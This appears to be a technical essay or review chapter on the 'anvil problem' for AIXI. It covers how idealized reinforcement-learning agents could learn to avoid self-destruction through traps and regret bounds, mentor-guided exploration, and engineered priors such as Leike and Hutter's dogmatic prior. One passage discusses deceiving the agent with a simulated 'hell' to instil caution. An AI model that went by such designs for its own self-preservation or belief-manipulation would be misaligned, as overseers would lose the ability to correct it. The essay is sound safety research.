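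The middle value is high because the lowest reward in this environment is 1. An agent that assumes the worst still expects a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. It also expects an extra 1 at each step it reaches by gambling successfully, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3.

If the environment could also give a reward of 0, the worst continuation would be zero forever, and the middle value would fall to 2/3. So when rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent makes the same choices whether it treats the shortfall as death or as pessimistic ignorance. Pessimistic ignorance also solves the problem with negative rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the agent expects −1 at every step after the predictions stop, so it has no incentive to make them stop. However, Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the shortfall as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An agent that rescales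 instead has no estimate of its chance of death, and is as sure of its survival as Bensinger feared.

### What a smashed computer predicts

To solve the anvil problem, AIXI needs hypotheses that produce percepts while its computer works and stop when an anvil smashes the computer. Bensinger offers two reasons to doubt that AIXI will give such hypotheses much weight.

One reason is that a machine that can also halt is more complicated than one that can only produce 0s and 1s, so by his argument about program length, the simplest program that fits the agent's past will not contain a rule for stopping that has never yet applied. His other reason, given in the discussion beneath the dialogue, is that a halting program describes the wrong event. It predicts that everything ends, including AIXI, rather than that the world continues without AIXI.

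Wyeth replied that even without machines that halt, AIXI considers histories that end, because some machines run forever but stop producing output. He accepts that the probability of such an ending tends to zero as the agent survives, but sees no reason why it could not be the most plausible prediction in particular cases. He repeats the point in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, where he calls Bensinger's discussion of death somewhat incorrect for overlooking these machines.

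Wyeth doesn't describe a machine of this kind, but one example would be a program that simulates a room with a computer in it and produces a percept each time the simulated camera delivers an image to the simulated computer. When a simulated anvil crushes the computer, the simulation continues. People come in and sweep up the pieces, but the program never produces another percept, because no more images reach the computer. The program contains no halt instruction and no special rule for death. It also answers Bensinger's second objection, since it describes a world that continues without the agent. A programmer would have to add a rule about where to get further percepts, so in this case the immortal version would be longer.

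Bensinger could answer with a different program, which copies the contents of certain simulated memory cells at every tick of the simulated clock. It would keep copying whatever remained in those cells after the agent was destroyed, again without a special rule. Both programs are natural ways to extract percepts from a simulated world, and the choice of universal machine determines which is shorter. So Bensinger has not shown that programs that stop are always at a disadvantage, and Wyeth has not shown that AIXI would favour them where it matters.

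Here experience can help, because the two programs make different predictions about a power cut. Suppose the engineers switch the agent's computer off at 10 p.m. and on again at 6 a.m. The program that waits for images predicts that the clock on the wall will jump eight hours between one percept and the next. The program that copies memory at every tick predicts eight hours of blank or frozen percepts, which the agent never receives. After a few nights, the agent should be confident that it gets percepts only while its computer is running. Armok_GoB, a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, similarly suggested teaching AIXI that time skips forward whenever the voltage to its hardware fails. The agent would then expect destruction to be a skip that never ends.

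But somebody has ended every skip so far, so the agent may expect a rescue, as it did with the repaired motors. AIXI discounts rewards by the step, not the hour, so a night without power doesn't reduce the value it places on later rewards. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will rebuild its computer and restore its memory, the falling anvil only lowers the value of its future from 50 to 45, even if the repair takes a century.

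## Fatal mistakes: learning where some errors are permanent

The agent survived every lesson discussed so far, from broken arms to power cuts, and could learn from it. Critics of AIXI reply that an agent cannot learn this way from the mistakes that matter most, because they destroy it. If it drops an anvil on its processor to find out what happens, it cannot use the result. This reply applies to any agent that learns by acting, whatever it believes about its own hardware. Learning theorists have studied the problem for years, mostly without discussing the anvil example, and have proved a good deal about it.

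### Traps, and the habit of assuming them away

Theorists measure a learning agent by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. An agent that learns well makes most of its mistakes early, so its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps and its average per step tends to zero.

Traps make it impossible to learn safely by trial and error alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. If a robot that would have earned 0.5 per step crushes its computer, it falls another 0.5 behind with every step afterward, and no later action can make up the loss.

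Most proofs that a learning algorithm works assume that there are no traps. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some theorists assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that it returns to the start after every attempt, as in a video game when the character dies. When actions have no lasting effects, theorists need only limit how bad a single reward can be. Under any of these assumptions, an agent can safely try everything because it can always make up for a bad start.

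Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider the assumption that the world has no traps to be worse than an ordinary simplification. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world that has them, because its designers did not account for complete failure.

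### Two doors

A small example shows why theorists make the assumption anyway. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a room with a reward of 0 at every step, and neither room has an exit. The good door is on the left in version A of this world and on the right in version B, and the agent has no way to perceive beforehand which version it is in.

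Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability *p*. Over *T* steps, its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*T* in version A and *pT* in version B. The two add up to *T*, so the regret is *T*/2 or more in at least one version. The agent learns which version it is in only after entering a room, when it can no longer use that knowledge.

Waiting does not help. Suppose the agent can also stay in the corridor and earn 0.5 per step. If it stays there forever, its regret is *T*/2 in both versions. Any mixture of waiting and guessing also has an average regret of *T*/2 across the two versions, so its worst-case regret is at least *T*/2.

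With an anvil, most people would choose the corridor without hesitation. They give up whatever treasure the anvil might bring because they already believe that dropping it on a computer destroys the computer. AIXI's hypothesis class contains some worlds where the anvil brings treasure and others where it ends all reward, and the agent can't find out which is true by trying and still use the answer.

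Two papers examine how much regret caution causes. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) defines this as the smallest possible regret for a policy that must be safe in two possible worlds and has at least a given chance of never committing itself. In the corridor, the only policy that is safe in both versions never opens a door, so the smallest possible regret is *T*/2. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments on gambling problems with a trap. When the world was fairly safe, an agent that planned for the worst case had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

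### When an agent like AIXI is certain to learn

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows when AIXI's method is certain to succeed. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per step tends to the best possible average. Hutter proves that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, then so is the Bayesian policy, which maximises the weighted sum over the class as AIXI does.

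The proof is short. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the best possible average reward in environment $\nu$, $V^{\xi}_\nu$ the Bayesian policy's average there, and $V^{\tilde p}_\nu$ the average of some self-optimizing policy. The Bayesian policy has the highest weighted sum of rewards, so its weighted sum of shortfalls is no larger than anyone else's. No shortfall is negative, so each one, multiplied by its weight, is at most the whole sum:

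$$w_\nu\,\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\xi}_\nu\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\rho} w_\rho\,\big[V^*_\rho - V^{\tilde p}_\rho\big]$$

As time goes on, every shortfall on the right tends to zero, so the one on the left does too.

Hutter showed that the condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and in an ergodic one the agent never permanently loses access to any state. The condition fails for any class that contains both versions of the two doors, because every policy averages at most 0.5 in one of them. AIXI's full hypothesis class contains both, so the theorem does not cover AIXI in the setting where the anvil problem arises.

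Hutter also proved that the Bayesian policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The result requires no assumption about traps, but it is a weak guarantee. In the two-door example, every value of *p* gives a Pareto-optimal policy, because a better chance in version A always means a worse chance in version B.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter responded with a weaker standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) defends the standard, arguing that nobody can guarantee bounded regret when there are many different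 traps, but one can still require an agent to make the best of its situation.

The agent in the bad room passes this test, since no agent could earn anything there. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a simple method meets a version of the standard. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. To prove that its regret is sublinear, they had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

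### Curiosity killed the cat

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that meets the weaker standard will eventually destroy itself, unless it loses the means to do so.

The main assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum, which would mean nearly the highest possible reward from then on. An agent in such a heaven could stop exploring. The result also holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

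According to the theorem, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The proof works for any event, so "destroyed" could mean that all later rewards are 0, that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or whatever a human judge would count as destruction. "Incapacitated" means that, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring about its destruction with even some small fixed probability. A similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents covers opportunities that come up regularly.

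The proof relies on a lemma called Try Everything, which applies to any computable plan, such as lifting the anvil and letting go, and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Some program generates a world exactly like the real one, except that the next time the agent carries out the plan in that situation, it gets the highest reward forever after. Because a program generates this world, the agent has to do well in it, but it can't tell this world from the real one without carrying out the plan. If it stopped after any number of attempts, it would fail in the world where one more attempt would have earned the highest reward. It therefore has to keep repeating the plan forever. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and no chance of surviving forever.

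However well the agent understands anvils, it must eventually drop the next one, even if it is 99.9% sure that doing so will be fatal.

The theorem is less grim than the word "incapacitated" suggests. A robot whose engineers have bolted down every anvil and locked its case would count as incapacitated, though it might work usefully for centuries. Cohen and colleagues answer that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer harm itself, and point out that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. The theorem also does not specify a timescale, so an agent that becomes less curious every year might be destroyed by something else first.

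### AIXI may stop trying

This theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Later work showed that it does not meet even the weak version of the standard, as Hutter had conjectured it would. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from exploring, so it may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this date never comes, and that earlier dates are more likely than later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 forever is worth 0.5. At the start, trying the uncertain button once is worth 0.5875, so an agent that maximises expected reward has to explore early on. But if it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns a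 probability of 102/103 to the button never giving a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455. It then goes back to the reliable button for good, so it never finds out if the other one starts giving rewards at step 101.

Cohen and colleagues think this restraint is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

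If AIXI avoids actions it believes are disastrous, it may never correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal prior under which AIXI is almost certain that any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy, however foolish, as long as it yields a little reward, and never collects the evidence that would show its belief is false. This caution also does not guarantee survival, because an agent whose prior favours treasure at the bottom of a cliff may jump, and the first jump would kill it.

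### Letting a mentor explore

If an agent can't learn about fatal mistakes by making them, it has to get its caution from someone else. Like Cyan and Wyeth, Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who may break an arm but not her neck while learning which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

Their own agent, called Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor. It starts with a prior over environments, as AIXI does, and a second prior over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it estimates how much it would learn, about the world and about the mentor, if the mentor took over for a while. It then hands over with probability

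$$\beta \;=\; \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\,\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that the agent, *k* steps ago, expected to gain from *m* steps under the mentor's control, and $\eta$ sets how readily the agent hands over control in order to learn. The fractions add up to 1, so $\beta$ never exceeds 1. The formula includes older estimates so that an agent that could learn from a long demonstration has a fair chance of watching all of it. When Mentee does not hand over control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs.

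The guarantee is that the probability of Mentee handing over to the mentor tends to zero, and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position. The first part holds because both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. The proof requires a computable environment, a mentor whose policy is among those Mentee considers, and a discount that keeps the agent from looking ever further ahead. It gives no rate for either part.

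The paper on Mentee acknowledges that the agent's exploration is safe but that the agent as a whole may not be. Suppose Mentee is at the top of the cliff and believes that jumping has a 5% chance of leading to the treasure and a 1% chance of leading to permanent zero reward. If it does not hand control to its mentor at that step, it jumps, just as AIXI would. The guarantee still holds after the fall, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from the bottom of the cliff.

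The experiment put Mentee and other agents in a 10 × 10 grid where some cells held a dispenser that often gave a reward of 1, and others held a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The three rivals explored until they fell into traps, even though they had started by giving each cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap. The test did not include AIXI.

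### Doing only what the mentor might do

Kosoy's agent can't jump off the cliff as easily, because it checks each action against what it knows of its mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the hypotheses' current weights, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and watches what happens.

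Kosoy requires a "sane" advisor, one that never takes an action that leads into a trap and that, in every state, has at least some fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe, and the agent takes only such actions on its own as long as the true hypothesis is still on its list. The agent drops hypotheses once their weight becomes small enough, so it may drop the true one, but this risk shrinks as it plans further ahead.

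The agent can become much better than its advisor, even if the advisor usually chooses badly among safe actions. It also needs proportionally less delegation over longer planning horizons. If the horizon is 16 times longer, the number of delegated steps only doubles, and regret grows by a factor of 8 while the reward at stake grows by a factor of 16.

The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the constants are large. Both bounds contain the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, which is over 30,000 for a thousand hypotheses. Designers also have to fix the horizon in advance.

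### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't wait until it has watched the mentor in each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore lets the agent apply what it has learned to similar states. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

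Similarity alone is not enough. The paper divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the right action in one section is independent of the right action in any other. An agent that rarely asks its mentor has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess is slightly risky, but the risks accumulate. After 5,000 wrong guesses with a 0.1% risk each, the agent has less than a 1% chance of having avoided a catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if its mentor never would.

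The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other is local generalization:

$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do there. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, if $L$ = 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, the extra risk is at most 0.2 percentage points.

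The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a rule for when to ask the mentor. The learning method keeps weights on the possible policies, updates them when the mentor answers, and proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks again. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the rule for asking keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

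In this model the agent only had to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that also seek reward, in worlds with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Its guarantee, unlike Mentee's, compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's original position, so the agent fails if it ends up in the bad room while its mentor enters the good one.

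The table gives the known rates, without constants and logarithms. *T* is the number of steps, *H* is the planning horizon 1/(1 − *γ*), and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation.

| Agent | Loss compared with its standard | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (2020) | Tends to zero from its current position, rate unknown | Probability per step tends to zero, rate unknown |
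| Delegative reinforcement learning (2019) | Regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ | Grow as $H^{1/4}$ |
| Asking for help, catastrophe only (2024) | Extra chance of catastrophe shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | Grow as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
| Asking for help, with reward (2025) | Regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | Grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The rates in the last row are very slow when a situation takes many numbers to describe. If we ignore constants, an agent that needs one number asks for help on about 3% of a million steps. An agent that needs ten asks on more than half of them, and a robot with a camera needs far more than ten. The 2025 paper concedes that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but predicts that starting with a set of examples would reduce the number of questions a good deal.

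Local generalization is also a demanding assumption for anvils. Holding an anvil just beside a computer is harmless, but letting go of it 20 centimetres further left is fatal. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They answer that a good description would treat spots just below and just above that size as very different. This is true, but a description that treats "anvil beside the computer" as very different from "anvil above the computer" already contains much of what the agent was supposed to learn. They also acknowledge that the agent needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

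### What the mentor has to know

The trainer who punished the agent for lifting an anvil had to recognise each hazard in time to press the button. The mentor in these proofs needs less knowledge, because it only has to avoid hazards, for whatever reason. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that they are dangerous. Kosoy's agent, which does nothing on its own unless it is confident that the advisor might do it, would avoid them too, but for the same reason it would avoid many new actions that are harmless and useful.

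This partly answers Bensinger's complaint that a trained agent learns what its designers think is deadly instead of what is deadly. But it works only if the mentor's habits suit the agent's body. A mentor who looks after a robot as they would themselves might rinse its dusty case with water. A sane advisor must also act safely in every state, including those no person has been in before.

Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor of any quality, but they guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. This guarantee offers little protection in the long run if the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent at all when no safe mentor exists.

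Liaw and Plaut studied what an agent can do when it has nobody to ask. Their agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and at every step it can follow this policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it is similar in similar situations.

They proved that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it always acts on the first step without checking how unfamiliar the situation is. They also proved that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is very unfamiliar. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and it stops acting wherever the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear if the situations arise independently from a fixed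 distribution.

Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot beside an anvil. The proof no longer applies to a robot halfway down a cliff with an injured climber on its back, because doing nothing there is not safe.

Liaw and Plaut's agent can learn caution from a near miss because it sees a reward whenever it acts. The agents that Plaut and colleagues designed to ask for help can't, because they learn only from the mentor's answers. The 2025 paper mentions learning from near misses as future work, and gives the example of someone who is more careful with food after serious food poisoning. Xia's pains and broken motors are lessons of this kind, so the theorems about asking for help neither support nor refute them.

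### Safety without an idea of death

No result in this section requires the agent to represent its own destruction. Kosoy defines traps only in terms of states and rewards. Plaut and colleagues' agents never observe a catastrophe, or even a reward, and know only which situations resemble those they have asked their mentor about. If the assumptions hold, such an agent can avoid a fatal mistake almost as reliably as its mentor. This is stronger evidence than the informal arguments gave that an agent can learn to avoid destroying itself without being able to represent its destruction.

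However, the proofs also assume that the agent's learning method keeps working whatever happens in the world. An agent in the bad room still chooses an action at every step, although its choices no longer matter. On a real robot, the rule for asking for help runs on a processor that an anvil or a magnet can damage. A magnet that disturbed the comparison between situations could make the robot stop asking when it most needed help, and the theorems do not cover this case. A mentor can prevent it by keeping magnets away from the processor, if the mentor knows what they do to it.

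## Priors that make the agent avoid destruction from the start

A mentor can prevent an agent's mistakes only while present, whereas a prior works without supervision and affects the agent's first action. A prior's effect can also last indefinitely. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of the actions it never takes. If designers could make AIXI believe from the start that dropping an anvil on its computer ends all reward, it would never drop the anvil, and so would never collect the evidence that could change that belief.

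The designers would still have to change AIXI's prior to reflect that belief. Xia suggests several ways to do this in Bensinger's dialogue, and later work on universal priors has added others.

### Deleting hypotheses

Xia first suggests listing percepts that reliably show that death is imminent. The designers then delete every hypothesis in which the agent still gets more than the minimum reward after such a percept, and scale up the weights of the rest. If the list includes the sight of an anvil falling towards the computer, all the remaining hypotheses predict only the minimum reward after the agent sees it.

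Bensinger answers that nobody could list all the hypotheses to delete. The designers could easily delete every hypothesis that predicts a reward after a certain date, but they can't know when an accident will happen. To cover accidents, they would have to work out in advance every sequence of pixels that a camera might record just before the agent's destruction.

A program that recognises falling anvils could replace the list, but it would sometimes be wrong. If the anvil missed and the agent went on earning 0.5 per step, Bayes' rule could not update the agent's beliefs, because every remaining hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of zero. The designers could avoid this by reducing the weight of the unwanted hypotheses to a thousandth instead of deleting them. But a single near miss would then refute all the hypotheses that predict certain death, and the agent would lose its caution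 completely. Favouring hypotheses in which a falling anvil is fatal 90% of the time would be safer, because each near miss would only divide their odds by ten.

The edit also applies only to what the agent perceives. If the agent covers its camera before dropping the anvil, it never sees the warning sign, and the hypotheses that predict a reward afterwards are still in the class.

### A symbol for death

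Xia also proposes adding a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s of AIXI's percepts to represent death. Bensinger replies that a label changes nothing, since AIXI would predict a 2 and then predict more 0s and 1s. So Xia also deletes every hypothesis in which a 2 is followed by anything but another 2. This rule is easy to write down and doesn't need a list of pixels.

The DEATH symbol gives AIXI a state it can never leave, but the ordinary hypothesis class already includes such states. One example is Martin and colleagues' death percept, which carries zero reward and repeats forever. AIXI still lacks a reason to expect that state after an anvil falls. Bensinger's argument about program length applies to DEATH as it did to halting, since some shorter program always predicts that the usual percepts will continue. Programs that wait for images from a working computer may be an exception, as the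 power cuts showed, but the new symbol doesn't favour them.

The designers could give extra weight to every program that contains DEATH. In some of these programs death follows dropping the anvil, and in others it follows putting the anvil down or sitting still. If the designers raise all the weights by the same factor, the agent will expect death more overall but will be no better at predicting which actions lead to it.

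### A simulated hell

Xia also proposes to deceive AIXI about its past. The engineers would switch it on in a simulation of hell and only later connect it to a body. AIXI would then remember hell from before it had a body, and might conclude that it will return there if it loses the body.

Bensinger expects the false belief to cause other errors. The simplest program that produces both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in unforeseen ways, so the agent could become afraid of harmless things or confused about unrelated ones. Xia replies that AIXI would test and correct such errors. Bensinger answers that Xia's proposal relies on hell being too frightening to test. He adds that if AIXI does investigate safely, it will learn that some people once put it in a hell chamber, and that this has nothing to do with anvils.

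He also thinks the plan gets the order wrong. He cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an agent with sound beliefs and almost any goal will have reasons to avoid death. An agent that starts with a fear of death and unsound beliefs is much less likely to develop sound beliefs.

The deception would be milder if hell were just a blank screen with zero reward, which for AIXI has the same value as death if it lasts forever. But the only hell the agent remembers ended, so it may expect the next one to end too. If the first hell was long enough, discounting would still leave the agent little reason to go through another for the rewards that follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 if it starts now, but only about 0.004 if it starts after 1,000 steps of zero reward.

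The engineers would still have to make AIXI associate hell with losing its body. AIXI has seen only one change from hell to the laboratory, and "the first 1,000 steps were bad" describes that change at least as briefly as "steps without a body are bad".

### Starting with knowledge

Designers could also give AIXI true information from the start. V_V, the commenter who suggested a program with a simulated agent inside it, thought that people cope with the risk of fatal mistakes through "a combination of innate priors and tutoring", and that something similar could work for AIXI. Cyan did not object to giving an AI true information, but was not convinced that AIXI would need it.

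One way to give AIXI a prior that helps it avoid destruction is to use Bayes' rule to update the universal prior on a long history that AIXI did not live through, such as a million recorded steps in which a robot's camera shows falling objects and broken machines. AIXI then starts its life with the updated prior. Cohen and Hutter (2020) similarly suggest, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that their own agent could treat what it learned from a mentor's actions as its new prior.

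AIXI would learn from the recordings that anvils crush computers. But truthful recordings can't show what happens to AIXI's percepts after an anvil crushes its computer, because that hasn't happened. Whether AIXI treats its own computer as an exception to physics therefore still depends on the original prior.

A participant in the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI* imagined connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code. They expected AIXItl to replace itself very quickly with something useless, because it would start without a good model of self-modification. They added that any agent without detailed information about its environment would have this problem.

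Designers could supply a theory instead of a history. Xia points out that AIXI's hypothesis class already contains programs that reason well about hardware, including a simulated copy of Bensinger. Bensinger agrees, but doubts that AIXI would give these programs enough weight or rely on them at the right times.

The designers can give an expert as much weight as they like. Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior is still universal after most of its weight is moved to any single environment in the class. The designers could therefore write a program that models the laboratory, the robot and the processor, with no reward after the processor breaks, and give it 99% of the weight.

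That program would have to predict everyday percepts very well to keep its weight. Suppose it gives each camera image a probability 1% lower than the rest of the prior does. Its odds of 99 to 1 would fall to even after about 460 steps, and after 1,000 steps it would have less than half a percent of the weight. The agent would then stop avoiding anvils because of a small error in how the engineers modelled the lighting.

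### A belief that experience cannot refute

The frightening hypothesis avoids this problem if it copies the predictions of all the others, as a commenter explained on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum post about Leike and Hutter's results. If a hypothesis about hell also predicts a particular reward for obedience, AIXI can reject it when that reward doesn't arrive. The commenter's version of hell instead returns the same rewards and observations that a standard universal prior predicts, so obedience never produces evidence against it.

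Leike and Hutter built their "dogmatic prior" on this principle. They start with any universal prior $\xi$ and any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Then they mix the two:

$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac12\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

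The mixture $\xi'$ is also a universal prior. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so their posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, deviating can be worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because $\nu$ contributes nothing to that value. This gives the theorem that AIXI takes only the action $\pi$ prescribes whenever $\pi$ has an expected value of more than $\varepsilon$ under the original prior.

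As an example, take a robot in a room with an anvil. Staying put earns 0.1 per step, so it is worth 0.1. The robot gives a probability of 95% to the hypothesis that any other behaviour brings zero reward forever. Even if the remaining 5% promised the highest possible reward for dropping the anvil, that would be worth only

$$0.95 \times 0 \;+\; 0.05 \times 1 \;=\; 0.05$$

The robot therefore never drops the anvil, but it also never leaves the room. After a million steps it is still 95% sure that leaving would be a disaster, because none of its observations are evidence about what would happen if it left.

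Suppose the robot sees a fire that will reach its computer and end its rewards in *n* steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth $0.1 \times (1 - 0.99^n)$, which is at least 0.05 until fewer than 69 steps remain. Until then, no reward outside the room could make the robot leave. If the corridor gives a reward of 0.1 per step, as the room did, the robot leaves only when it has about five steps left. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI as breaking out of its dogma only when it has little to lose.

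The threat also works only if the agent cares about the future. An agent that counts only its next reward is, in their words, "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it."

### Universality does not choose the right fear

The dogmatic prior is a universal prior that can make AIXI permanently cautious without any experience of danger. But the same construction works for any other computable policy, including one that lifts the anvil and drops it on the computer. AIXI would then assign very high probability to ending up in hell if it did *not* drop the anvil, and it would drop the anvil as long as the expected reward from doing so was high enough under the original prior.

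Leike and Hutter give several milder examples. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They also consider a well-known measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Under some universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high on this measure as any policy can.

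Another of their priors removes the preferences of an AIXI agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. On a suitably chosen universal machine, every program begins with *m* bits that scramble the agent's actions, and the machine averages over every possible way of scrambling them. The agent's percepts during those steps then don't depend on what it does, so every policy is equally good, and whether the agent drops the anvil depends only on how it breaks ties.

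A designer might hope to avoid such priors by requiring a reasonable universal machine. For prediction, the choice of machine matters less in the long run because different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate (Neth, 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). But an agent that never leaves its room doesn't get the data that would make its beliefs converge.

"Reasonable" is also hard to define. Leike and Hutter call their bad machines unnatural and consider excluding them by requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine each be able to simulate the other with a short program. This only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The rule would also have to be very strict, because by their bound the dogmatic machine in the robot example needs only about five extra bits to run any ordinary program. They also describe Markus Müller's earlier attempt to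 find natural machines by averaging over how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the average he needed does not exist.

Designers who used an ordinary programming language would probably not create a dogmatic prior by accident, but they would also have no particular reason to expect a prior that makes the agent avoid anvils. They could instead build a narrower dogmatic prior on purpose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of the theorem by pairing every environment in the class with a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates, and giving the twin far more weight. The designers could write twins that end all reward only when the agent crushes its own processor. The robot could then leave the room but would still avoid the anvil. However, each twin needs a rule that recognises, from the agent's history and next action, that the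 processor is about to break, and such a rule is a more general form of the list of pixels that nobody could write.

The usual remedy for a bad prior is more exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on a randomly chosen hypothesis. This would correct the robot's unfounded fear of leaving its room, but it would also lead the robot to test its well-founded fears. Leike and Hutter warn that one such exploring agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

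### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

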